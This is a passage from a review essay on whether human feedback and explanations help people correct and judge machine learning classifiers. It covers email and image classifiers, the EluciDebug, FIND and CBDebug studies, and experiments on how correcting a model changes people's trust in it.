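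The income task was much harder. If there are two categories and a reviewer is right with probability $r$ whatever the model predicts, she corrects a share $r$ of the model's errors and makes a share $1 - r$ of its correct labels wrong. Therefore $p^* = r$, and she improves the labels only if she is more accurate than the model on the items she reviews. For the late model's queries, $r$ was between 0.54 and 0.59. The model was probably right on not much more than half of these profiles, since it had selected them because its predictions were uncertain, so its labels may have been about as accurate as the participants'.

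In a short session, a reviewer of the strong classifier may also find no mistakes to correct and be able only to confirm its labels. In a random sample of 20 emails, there is about a one in three chance that the strong classifier would make no mistakes, while the weak one would almost certainly make at least one. The errors that the strong classifier does make are likely to be harder to fix. For example, an email that says only "What a game last night!" contains nothing that would help either the classifier or the reviewer identify the sport.

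When an update spreads a correction beyond the reviewed items, a strong model also has more correct behaviour to damage. Suppose an update reverses the classifier's label on 100 random test emails. This would fix about 24 labels and make 76 wrong for the weak classifier, compared with about 6 fixed and 94 made wrong for the strong one. Accuracy stays the same only when half the reversed labels were wrong to begin with. To reach that point, the update has to reverse wrong labels about twice as often as chance with the weak classifier, and about nine times as often with the strong one.

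On average, the email participants' feedback improved even the strong classifier, but some individual updates probably made it worse. If the results followed a bell curve with the published averages and standard deviations, about 8 percent of the label updates and 4 percent of the word updates would have lowered the strong classifier's accuracy, compared with almost none for the weak classifier.

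A program might be able to spot some harmful corrections by also asking reviewers to rate the explanation. In the income study, people rated explanations of wrong predictions lower than explanations of right ones. When they rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was right. This second difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a program could at least ask for a second opinion when someone rejects a prediction and rates its explanation highly.

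Feedback to a strong model can still be worthwhile. An improvement of 1.4 percentage points means 140 fewer misfiled emails in every 10,000, which may well justify a few minutes of someone's time. The remaining errors may also be unusually serious, which average accuracy would not reflect.

### Frustration, trust and effort

Participants in the email experiments rated several statements on seven-point scales. These are the averages across all groups:

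| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Trust | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Willingness to use it | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Importance of being able to give feedback | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Expected change (4 = none) | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The differences in the first three rows are too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. These were separate experiments, so differences between the participants could have contributed, although both groups had similar experience with machine learning. The differences in the last two rows are too small to interpret.

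With the weak classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting, so people reacted worst when they saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected people to be frustrated because they couldn't fix the errors, but in their comments people mostly complained about the classifier's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious. The display may have made the classifier look worse than it was, because it sometimes highlighted words that pointed to the sport the classifier had not chosen. This happened less often with the strong classifier.

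Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected people's frustration with the strong classifier. But people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither saw an explanation nor gave feedback. Perhaps they saw little reason to give detailed advice to a program that seemed to be working. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports a result closer to the one for the weak classifier. People who could modify an imperfect forecasting algorithm were more satisfied with the process and more likely to use an algorithm again.

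In the income study, explanations helped people distinguish between the two models. Participants who saw explanations gave the early model an average trust rating of 2.42 out of 5 and the late model 2.99. This increase was significantly larger than in the group that saw no predictions.

People's satisfaction with a model they have trained depends on more than its accuracy. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers*, asked 12 blind people to teach a phone app to distinguish three similar bags of snacks, using 30 photos of each. The app was right 65 percent of the time on average when people tested it on their own photos. Participants were generally dissatisfied if its accuracy was below 60 percent, but one was satisfied at 40 percent, not much better than guessing among three bags. She thought the errors were probably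 her fault for training it badly. The person with the most accurate app was neutral, because it had taken "so much work to get that small amount of performance". These accuracies are rough because some people took very few test photos, and one took only three.

Users' satisfaction can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model needs more feedback. They may accept a model that hardly works because they blame themselves, or be dissatisfied with a good one because they find the training tedious.

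### Expecting the model to correct itself

Many people in the email experiments expected the classifier to improve even if nobody corrected it. After the 20 emails, participants predicted how the weak classifier would now label an email it had got wrong earlier. Of those who had given feedback, 82 percent thought it would get the email right, compared with 53 percent of the 60 who had given none.

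The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who guessed between the two sports would have been right about half the time. Others may have forgotten the classifier's earlier label and given the correct one. The ratings and comments are more convincing. Among the people who gave no feedback, 47 percent expected the weak classifier to do better on another set of emails, and 28 percent explained that it would learn from its mistakes. Only 13 percent recognised that it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that such programs "get better as they function and learn algorithms".

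Some of these people may have thought they were teaching the classifier. Everyone, including those in the groups without feedback, told the researchers the correct sport for each email, and they could easily have assumed that the classifier received these answers too.

Smith-Renner and colleagues had also predicted that explanations would strengthen the belief in self-correction, since people who can explain their mistakes often learn from them. Explanations had no significant effect on expected improvement in either experiment. Word feedback raised expectations compared with no feedback and, for the strong classifier, compared with label feedback too. Some people who could only correct labels said this wasn't enough and they would have liked to tell the classifier why it was wrong.

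People expected about the same improvement from both classifiers, but feedback added 7 to 10 points to the weak one and about 1 point to the strong one. Their expectations weren't necessarily wrong, because they were asked whether the classifier would do better or worse, not by how many points. Still, the similar expectations suggest that people have little sense of when further feedback stops being useful.

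Research on algorithmic advice has found nearly the opposite belief. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid such advice because they assume algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites earlier work in which people thought humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

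The findings are compatible if people think that algorithms learn, but not as well as humans do. The wording may also matter, because the email participants knew they were evaluating a "machine learning" model, and that name suggests that it learns. In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label. So people probably don't all assume that algorithms improve.

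Similar misunderstandings occur outside experiments. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports chat logs in which users wrote as if a programming assistant could remember earlier sessions, which it could not.

Reviewers have less reason to report an error if they think the model corrects itself or can never learn. None of these studies measured whether such beliefs change how much feedback people give. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling users what happens to their feedback and how accurate the model could become. For a classifier like their strong one, that would mean explaining that it won't improve without feedback, and that reviewing 20 more emails will probably raise its accuracy by about one percentage point.

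## Do explanations help people find and correct a model's faults?

For the email classifier with 76 percent accuracy in the previous section, explanations barely changed how much people's feedback helped. The evidence for EluciDebug is more favourable. Its users correct the model by editing the explanation, so they can delete a word the model shouldn't rely on as soon as they see it.

### Explanations that people can edit

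*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* describes a screen laid out like an ordinary email program, with some additions:

- A "why" panel shows a cloud of the words that affected the selected message. The larger the word, the more strongly it favours one folder, and its colour shows which. Below the cloud, a chart compares the number of messages in each folder, which also affects the prediction.
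- An "important words" panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add words, delete them, or drag a bar to change a word's weight.
- When the user types a new word, the program shows which messages contain it before she decides whether to add it.
- Arrows and grey shading mark whatever her last action changed, and an undo button restores any earlier state.

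The classifier starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders in the training mail, so that the panel can list them all without overwhelming the user. In the developers' tests, using up to 50 words did not make it more accurate.

Dragging a bar works through a detail of naive Bayes that the earlier examples left out. The classifier estimates the probability of word $w$ in category $c$ as

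$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

where $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in that category's training mail, the sums run over all words, and $p_{wc}$ is an imaginary extra count. It is normally 1, which keeps unseen words from having a probability of zero. Dragging the bar up increases it. Suppose "goalie" occurs 3 times in the hockey mail and the user drags its bar until the extra count is 6. The classifier now treats the word as if it had occurred 9 times. If she later labels more hockey mail and the real count rises to 5, the program raises the extra count to 10, so her advice keeps its share of the total as the training data grows.

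The researchers tested this on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version with no explanations and no way to change words. Everyone had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball folders. The classifier began with five labelled messages in each folder, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled.

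| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | – |
| F1 of the classifier they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on their labels, using all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each action by an EluciDebug user improved the F1 score about twice as much as an action in the labels-only group. But the labels-only classifier was limited to ten words, while EluciDebug users ended with about 36 on average. When the researchers removed this limit and retrained on everyone's labels, the labels-only group did better. Most text classifiers use all or nearly all the words in their training data, so for someone with half an hour and plenty of mail to label, labelling alone would probably have been better.

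That second comparison is also unfair to EluciDebug, because it ignores all the changes its users made to the words. Nobody tested those changes with a full vocabulary. After the same number of actions, EluciDebug users had classifiers at least as good as the other group's with either set of words, so the tool seems useful when there is little mail to label.

To measure understanding, the researchers gave participants three short messages about swimming and tennis, told them that a classifier had learned from these alone, and asked how it would sort 12 others and why. Both groups did well on words obviously linked to one of the sports, but on words without such a link, EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. A reviewer needs this kind of knowledge to spot a spurious feature. However, only EluciDebug users could see an "important words" panel during the test, so their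 score shows that they could read the panel but not that they had learned how the classifier works. Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, even though the "why" panel had displayed that size for half an hour.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of word feedback, because the comparison group had neither. The hockey and baseball experiments in the previous section varied the two independently, and word feedback accounted for most of the effect. The main value of EluciDebug's explanations may be that they give people something to edit.

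EluciDebug needs a classifier whose inputs are all readable words. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) extended the approach to neural networks in *FIND*. Their networks convert a text into a list of feature values, each of which responds to certain short phrases, and a final layer combines the values into a score for each category. FIND collects the phrases that activate a feature most strongly and displays them as a word cloud. If people judge the cloud irrelevant to the task, the program disables the feature:

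$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\big((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds the feature values, $\mathbf{W}$ holds the weights, $\mathbf{b}$ holds a constant for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. $\mathbf{Q}$ starts as a grid of ones. Disabling a feature changes its column to zeros, which cancels its weights. The program then retrains only the final layer.

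In this way, people recruited online improved classifiers trained on biased or unrepresentative data. One classifier sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses, and disabling features that mainly reflected gender reduced the difference between its error rates for men and women. The task suited the reviewers because anyone who reads English can tell that "she" and "her" don't indicate whether a person performs operations. The program also asked about each feature in turn, so the reviewers didn't have to think of looking for gender bias.

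### Faults that accuracy does not reveal

Overall accuracy can hide a fault like the gender features in FIND, just as it hid the double exclamation marks in the email sorter. Suppose half the birds in a photo collection are waterbirds, and 90 percent of each kind appear against their usual background, water or land. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 90 percent of the labels right but mislabels every duck standing in a field. Researchers can expose this fault by measuring worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst, but they must already suspect the background to calculate it.

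*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of this problem in plant research. A network that detected disease in images of sugar beet leaves performed well, but explanations showed that it relied partly on areas outside the leaf tissue. A plant scientist could reject such explanations, and the researchers used such feedback to retrain the network with a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues.

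In that case the fault occupied a visible region, and the people checking knew where to expect the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied less favourable conditions in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to depend on planted signals, then tried explanations that highlighted parts of the image, measured the influence of human concepts, or retrieved influential training examples. None of these reliably exposed the signal to someone who didn't know what it was, and they did especially badly with signals such as a blurred background. Blur is hard to identify from highlights because a highlighted background looks much the same whether the classifier is using the blur or the scenery. Highlights could also make a classifier appear to depend on a planted signal when it did not.

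*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, an earlier paper by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), reported more encouraging results for the explanation methods, which could reveal that a model relied on a background planted in its training images. But when participants had to decide whether a model was defective, they relied mainly on its predicted labels and made little use of the explanations.

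### Practitioners look where the errors are

Professionals have the same habit. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), 18 machine learning practitioners each spent an hour with a classifier for ten bird species, deciding whether it was ready to use. The researchers had chosen its training photos so that it would rely on misleading cues. For instance, Gila woodpeckers always appeared with a cactus in the training photos, and no other species did. Some test photos of the woodpeckers had no cactus, so this fault caused visible errors. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both the training and the test photos, so the classifier labelled them correctly for the wrong reason.

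Participants had saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the label, and tables that summarised in words the visual elements the classifier associated with each species. They could also search for particular elements and read a reference page about the birds.

Participants found 3.5 faults on average and seven at most. The average is generous because the researchers raised four specific failures with people after letting them explore on their own. The charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults and didn't want to debug by looking at features. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish how many of the faults people would have found just by looking through the misclassified photos.

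Most participants started from the table of errors and went to the species that the classifier confused most often. They didn't consider that the classifier might be using bad features to reach correct labels until the researchers prompted them. Some came across such features by accident, because the screen showed correctly labelled photos next to mislabelled ones for comparison.

The explanations also led people to false conclusions. Some assumed that the highlighted features were relevant if the label was right and irrelevant if it was wrong. Others decided what was wrong with the classifier after seeing only a few images. One participant decided that it relied too much on colour, found images that fitted this idea, and stopped looking for other faults. Only two participants asked how the program computed the saliency maps.

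In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would check a classifier that names rooms for blind people. The classifier was trained on polished photos from the web, but its users would take their own pictures at home. Although the researchers showed sample images that hinted at this and other hidden problems, three quarters of the participants with moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed searching for hidden faults only when prompted. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Some argued that a feature isn't a fault if it leads to the right answers, which is reasonable as long as the test photos resemble the ones users will take.

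These people knew what a kitchen looks like, so they didn't lack knowledge of the subject. The scenario closely resembles one the researchers used while designing the bird tool, so the two studies may share participants and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

### When reviewers know what to look for

Reviewers do much better if someone tells them what kind of fault to expect. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies classifiers that score an image on a set of concepts and then compute the label from those scores. To remove a concept, the program sets its weight to zero.

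Six computer science students reviewed classifiers for two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. The instructions described a wolf detector that had learned to detect snow instead, and asked the students to flag concepts that had nothing to do with the animal. In one type of classifier, a concept was a recurring image patch, illustrated with ten examples, and in the other it was a word or phrase such as "harbor" or "hooked seabird beak".

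The two students who reviewed the same classifier agreed on 98 percent of the bird concepts and 82 percent of the cat and dog concepts when the concepts were patches, but on only 51 and 45 percent when they were words. If these figures count every concept, random answers would have produced about as much agreement as the students reached with words. Words are harder to judge than patches such as one of bamboo, which is plainly not part of a bird. The list from which the classifiers drew their word concepts included "stripes" and "blackness", which could describe an animal or its surroundings.

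Finding the bad concepts didn't always repair the classifier. The table shows average worst-group accuracy in percent:

| | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| After removing concepts | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| After removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
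| After removal and CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removing concepts slightly helped the patch-based classifiers but seriously harmed the word-based ones. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is because the word-based classifiers used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches, and had relied on background concepts instead of useful ones. Ordinary retraining brought the fault back. For example, after "harbor", "lake" and "beach" were removed from one bird classifier, it learned to rely on "water".

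CBDebug, their own method, changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer predict the label. It makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between label and background, and trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled copy from the original. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ comes from the shuffled copy, the example gets the weight

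$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 - \eta_i}$$

In the bird collection described above, waterbirds on land make up 5 percent of the original photos. Shuffling raises this to 25 percent, because label and background then match only by chance. For a photo of a waterbird on land, $\eta$ = 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83 and the weight is 5. Waterbirds on water fall from 45 to 25 percent, so their weight is about 0.56. With these weights, both groups count equally and the background no longer helps predict the label. CBDebug also pastes or blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight photos without changing their labels.

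The results for the word-based bird classifiers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points after CBDebug, so the size of that gain is uncertain. It is also unclear how much the students contributed. When GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, flagged the words instead, average worst-group accuracy on the birds was 58.3 percent. Its instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object, and with a definition that precise, it takes little expertise to decide whether "harbor" is an attribute of a bird.

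### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A reviewer may also use an explanation just to decide whether to accept a label, which is difficult when she can't judge the item herself. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 English speakers checked a classifier's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. Each label came with three training examples of the digit the classifier had predicted.

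One group saw the examples most similar to the image under review. This is a common way to choose them, but it can make an error look convincing. If the classifier misreads a sloppy 6 as a 7, the nearest examples will be sloppy 7s that happen to look like a 6. The other group saw typical examples. To find them, the program takes the median of each pixel over all training images of a digit, which produces a standard version $P$. It then ranks each training image $N$ by

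$$L = \sum_{i} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P) \rVert^2$$

where the masks $M^i$ pick out the regions that matter most for recognising that digit. The three images with the lowest $L$ become the explanation.

People who saw typical examples judged 70 percent of the readings correctly, compared with 65 percent in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. The gain in accuracy came from wrong readings, which they rated as less plausible than the other group did. Both groups were about equally willing to accept correct readings. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

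The formula for $L$ doesn't include the image under review, so the method mostly shows people what the predicted digit normally looks like, which is the knowledge they lacked. A printed chart of the digits might have worked as well, but Ford and Keane compared only the two kinds of examples, with no group that was given a chart and no group that was given no explanations.

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), letting people interact with an explanation made no clear difference when they decided whether to accept a classifier's identifications of birds. The 18 participants had machine learning expertise, and half of the identifications were wrong. The classifier compared small squares of the photo with matching squares in training photos. In some sessions participants saw only these comparisons. In others they could also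 choose which squares the classifier should use and see whether its answer changed.

| | Fixed explanation | Steerable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Right identifications accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong identifications rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |

None of the differences is large enough to matter. Even experts accepted about 40 percent of the wrong identifications, and their break-even accuracy, calculated the same way as for the face task, is only about 80 to 82 percent.

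Steering gave people information, but they may have trusted an answer too much when it stayed the same. When a wrong answer didn't change after they chose new squares, they rejected it 53 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when the classifier switched to the right species. A classifier that has never learned what a cardinal's beak looks like can give the same wrong answer whichever squares a person chooses.

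### Why some explanations work and others don't

Knowledge of the subject helps. The practitioners in the bird study weren't bird experts, and the reference page gave them the knowledge they lacked only when they opened it. Two of them worked out that body colour separates gila from hairy woodpeckers, but they never looked up the pine grosbeak, so they missed that its females are yellow while the classifier had learned to look for red. In the income study in the previous section, explanations also helped only the people who had done well in practice. An explanation can sometimes supply the missing knowledge, as the typical digits did. But the room interviews show that knowledge is of little use to people who see no reason to check.

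The form of an explanation limits which faults even a knowledgeable reviewer can see. The bird classifier recognised monk parakeets by the colour green alone. A saliency map would highlight the bird's green body, the region a good classifier should also use, so a reviewer could not tell from the map that the classifier would mistake a green duck for a parakeet. A summary in words could show that the classifier relies on "green" and ignores shape. Text classifiers are easier to check because a highlighted word is usually the feature the model used. This may be one reason the results for EluciDebug and FIND look better than most results for images.

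The task people are given seems to matter at least as much. FIND's reviewers and the six students were told to judge each feature separately and reject irrelevant ones, and they found many. The practitioners had similar or better information and far more expertise, but they were asked an open question about whether the model was ready, and they mostly checked its errors. This comparison is across studies that used different models and tasks, and none of them gave two groups the same explanations and told only one group what to look for.

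Balayn and colleagues, who favour explanation-based debugging, think the disappointing results are mainly due to a lack of guidance. Participants who got stuck found faults once they heard how others had used the tool, so the researchers recommend hints, suggested sequences of steps and warnings about common misreadings. They also argue that better interfaces are more urgent than more complex explanations, since simple counts of visual elements had already revealed many faults. This is plausible, but a reviewer who expects a fault may also imagine one. The classifiers in their study all had faults, as did those that the students reviewed, so neither study can show how often people would "repair" a sound one. They could do so often, given how easily highlights mislead.

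Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their choice of task explains this result. Most of the birds were large and central, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image and people had little to add. The researchers expect steering to be more useful in cluttered scenes. Their experiment left the classifier itself unchanged, so it provides little evidence about whether the same corrections would have been useful as training data.

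Another argument for human review is that the alternatives have weaknesses too. Some programs look for spurious features automatically, but Enouen and Galhotra object that these programs rely on assumptions about how models learn such features, whereas an expert can decide case by case. For example, Gila woodpeckers live among cacti, so a birdwatcher in Arizona might want a classifier to keep using the cactus as a clue, but she would remove that clue for an app that also has to identify zoo birds. The choice depends on where people will use the classifier, so neither accuracy on the original photos nor a saliency map can settle it.

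Explanations can also be useful without being conclusive. When a saliency map highlights a cactus, the reviewer can test whether the classifier relies on it by covering the cactus and running the classifier again. If the label changes, she has evidence that doesn't depend on the map's accuracy. Only three of the 18 practitioners interviewed about the room classifier described doing anything like this. Most would have changed the training data or the model first, then checked whether accuracy went up.

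## Does correcting a model change what people think of it?

One practitioner in the room-classifier interviews stopped looking at saliency maps once a model seemed accurate enough. Reviewers' opinion of a model can affect how closely they check it. In a debugging session, they form that opinion while correcting the model's mistakes, and making those corrections may distort their opinion.

### Fixing errors and merely marking them

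Honeycutt and colleagues tested this in 2020 with their simulated face detector. They analyzed data from 153 people, who each reviewed three rounds of images. About half (78, judging by the published statistics) deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from this between rounds. The other 75 also looked for errors but only marked each image as right or wrong, and they believed their answers were going to the researchers.

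Within each half, the detector's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others and stayed at 80 for the rest. People who fixed the boxes trusted the detector less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who only marked errors, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01) but modest. Fixing boxes accounted for 3.5 percent of the variation in the estimates and 4.9 percent of the variation in trust. The researchers show the average estimates only in a chart, but their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations on each measure. With a gap that size, a random person who fixed boxes would have a lower opinion of the detector than a random person who only marked errors about 62 percent of the time.

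Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a detector trusted it less than people who didn't, even when the detector improved. They had predicted that correcting it would raise trust if it then improved and lower trust if it didn't. They based this prediction on research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it.

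Participants who saw the detector improve noticed the improvement, rating its change 1.4 standard deviations higher than those who saw it stay the same. They were also more convinced that it was using their corrections properly, although nobody's corrections affected it. But the trend in the detector's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. Pesenti and colleagues likewise found that the order of a model's errors had no significant effect on people's ratings of it (p = 0.909 and 0.821 in their two experiments).

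People's estimates of the detector's accuracy didn't closely follow its actual changes. The gap between the estimated and true accuracy varied from round to round, in a way that depended on the trend in accuracy. If people had followed the changes closely, the gap would have stayed about the same. Honeycutt and colleagues call the variation unsurprising because the true accuracy differed between rounds, but the gap already accounts for those differences because it is measured from the true accuracy in each round.

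The 2020 experiment cannot show why fixing boxes lowered people's opinions of the detector, because the two groups differed in other ways too. Those who fixed boxes also believed the detector was learning from them, and they waited 45 seconds after each round.

### Three experiments with a model that never changed

In the first of their three experiments of 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues varied the two main factors independently. Some people fixed the detector's boxes, while others only marked its errors. Within each group, only some people heard that the detector would update. The detector was right 80 percent of the time in every round.

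The other two experiments used the classifier that sorted textbook excerpts into history and computer science. Its accuracy also stayed at 80 percent, and it highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each label. One group reviewed its outputs for what they believed was quality control, another corrected its labels, and a third corrected its labels and edited the list of five words. In the first text experiment, everyone read the excerpts in the same order. In the second, computer science students replaced the crowd workers, and the researchers varied the order of the rounds.

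| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Variation due to round | 2.2% | 16.6% | 4.5% |
| Effect of feedback type on perceived accuracy | p = 0.050 | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |

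People thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, although neither had changed. This happened in all the groups, including those who were told nothing about an update, so neither correcting the model nor expecting it to learn explains the trend. In the second text experiment, people also found the highlighted words more relevant in the last round than in the first. Editing the words did not significantly change how relevant they seemed.

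Varying the order tested whether the rise in the first text experiment came from the particular sequence of excerpts, for instance because the classifier's silliest mistakes happened to come early. The rise appeared again, and Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the sequence wasn't responsible. But round now explained only 4.5 percent of the variation, down from 16.6 percent, so the sequence may well have caused a good part of the original rise. The change from crowd workers to students could also have contributed to the decrease.

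An estimate can become more accurate as it drifts. If a classifier's accuracy stays at 80 percent, someone who guesses 70 percent after the first round and 78 percent after the third is wrong to think it improved, but her last guess is closer to the truth. The researchers compared the estimates between rounds and did not test how far they were from 80 percent. They also seem to have asked slightly different questions in the two tasks. People in the face task estimated the detector's accuracy in the round they had just finished, while people in the text task estimated how likely the classifier was to label an excerpt correctly, which they could answer using everything they had seen so far.

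### The abstract and the results disagree

In the 2026 paper's face experiment, where the task had objectively correct answers, Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. For perceived accuracy, they report p = 0.050 and describe it as not significant, and the F statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. These results don't support the abstract, where they write that feedback lowered both measures whether or not the system improved, or the introduction, where they describe both differences again and call the one in perceived accuracy significant.

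People who fixed boxes rated the change in the detector more negatively than people who only marked errors, with a p-value just below 0.05. This is hardly stronger evidence than the result for perceived accuracy, where the p-value was just above 0.05. The researchers tested several measures without adjusting for the number of tests, and a result this close to the threshold would not survive that adjustment.

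The abstract's claim that improvement made no difference can only come from the 2020 experiment, because none of the 2026 experiments varied the model's accuracy.

The new experiment does not refute the old one, though. The gap in perceived accuracy was about 0.38 standard deviations, not much smaller than in 2020. The sample was smaller, and an experiment with 107 people would detect an effect as large as the original only about 60 percent of the time.

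The new experiment isn't an independent replication either. For two of its four groups, the researchers reused 2020 data from people who had seen the constant detector, and they recruited new participants only for the other two. If the 2020 groups were all about the same size, nearly half of the 107 people had already contributed to the original finding, so the similar gap is weaker evidence than it would be with all new participants. The main new result is that hearing about an update had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.676), which makes it more likely that the act of correcting caused the gap in 2020.

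### Do corrections make errors more memorable?

Honeycutt and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because only one of them involves opinion. Whether a box contains a face is objective, so a correction only fixes an error. The reviewer spends more time on errors than on right answers, remembers them better, and so overestimates how many the detector makes. Choosing the five words that best identify a history text is partly subjective, so a reviewer who edits the list may feel that she is bringing the classifier closer to her own way of thinking. This sense of control could offset the effect of the errors.

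The memory half of this explanation is plausible, but nobody tested what people remembered or whether they felt in control. The researchers also acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own. Their two tasks differed in several ways, including what participants saw. A box around a face is part of the detector's output, whereas the highlighted words explain a label. Explanations can change people's opinions by themselves. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same examples, predictions and corrections with and without explanations. Without explanations, only 35 percent believed the model had learned the right rule. With them, the students' confidence depended heavily on what the explanations showed.

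One result from the text experiments doesn't fit well with the theory that making objective corrections lowers people's opinion of a model. The people who only corrected labels were making objective corrections, since every excerpt clearly came from one subject or the other. If the theory were right, they should have given lower estimates than the group that believed it was doing quality control, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

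The errors in the text task weren't hard to spot, either. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75 percent of the errors or of the correct answers, which removed 5 of 149 people in the first text experiment and 4 of 111 in the face experiment. So it is doubtful that people lost trust in the face detector simply because its mistakes were more obvious.

A simpler explanation is that people remember the items they put more effort into. In the face task, people who fix boxes spend extra effort only on images the detector got wrong. The text task has two categories, so marking a label as wrong already corrects it. Editing the words takes effort, but people did it for right labels as well as wrong ones. Errors would therefore stand out in the face task and not in the text task, and subjectivity wouldn't be needed to explain the difference. An experimenter could test this by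 making people redraw every box, including the correct ones. If effort is the cause, the difference between fixing and marking should shrink, even though the task is as objective as before.

The hockey and baseball experiments don't fit the distinction between objective and subjective feedback either. With the weak classifier, correcting labels raised people's trust, even though the corrections were objective. Suggesting words also raised trust but lowered ratings of the classifier's accuracy. Because trust and perceived accuracy can move in opposite directions, a theory that predicts a single shift in opinion is probably too simple.

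### A debugging exercise meant to improve people's judgment

Correcting a model might teach people when to rely on it, if it shows them where the model fails. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI system's advice with ten words highlighted as an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

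Participants did this for ten reviews, then had a middle session with eight more, and finished with another ten. The advice was right on eight reviews in each set of ten. For three of the four groups, the middle session was a debugging exercise in which they adjusted the highlights and decided whether the advice was right. The program then showed them the answer and the highlights they should have changed. Of these groups, one saw the system's successes first, one saw its failures first, and one saw the reviews in random order. The control group handled the eight reviews like the others and got no feedback.

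The researchers expected the exercise to give people a more accurate idea of the system and to help them follow its advice when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. These are the averages for the debugging groups in the first and last sets of ten reviews:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the advice | 68% | 66% |
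| Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

None of the measures improved. A participant who followed the advice every time would have got 80 percent right, so people lowered their accuracy considerably by relying on their own judgment. They did this slightly more after the exercise.

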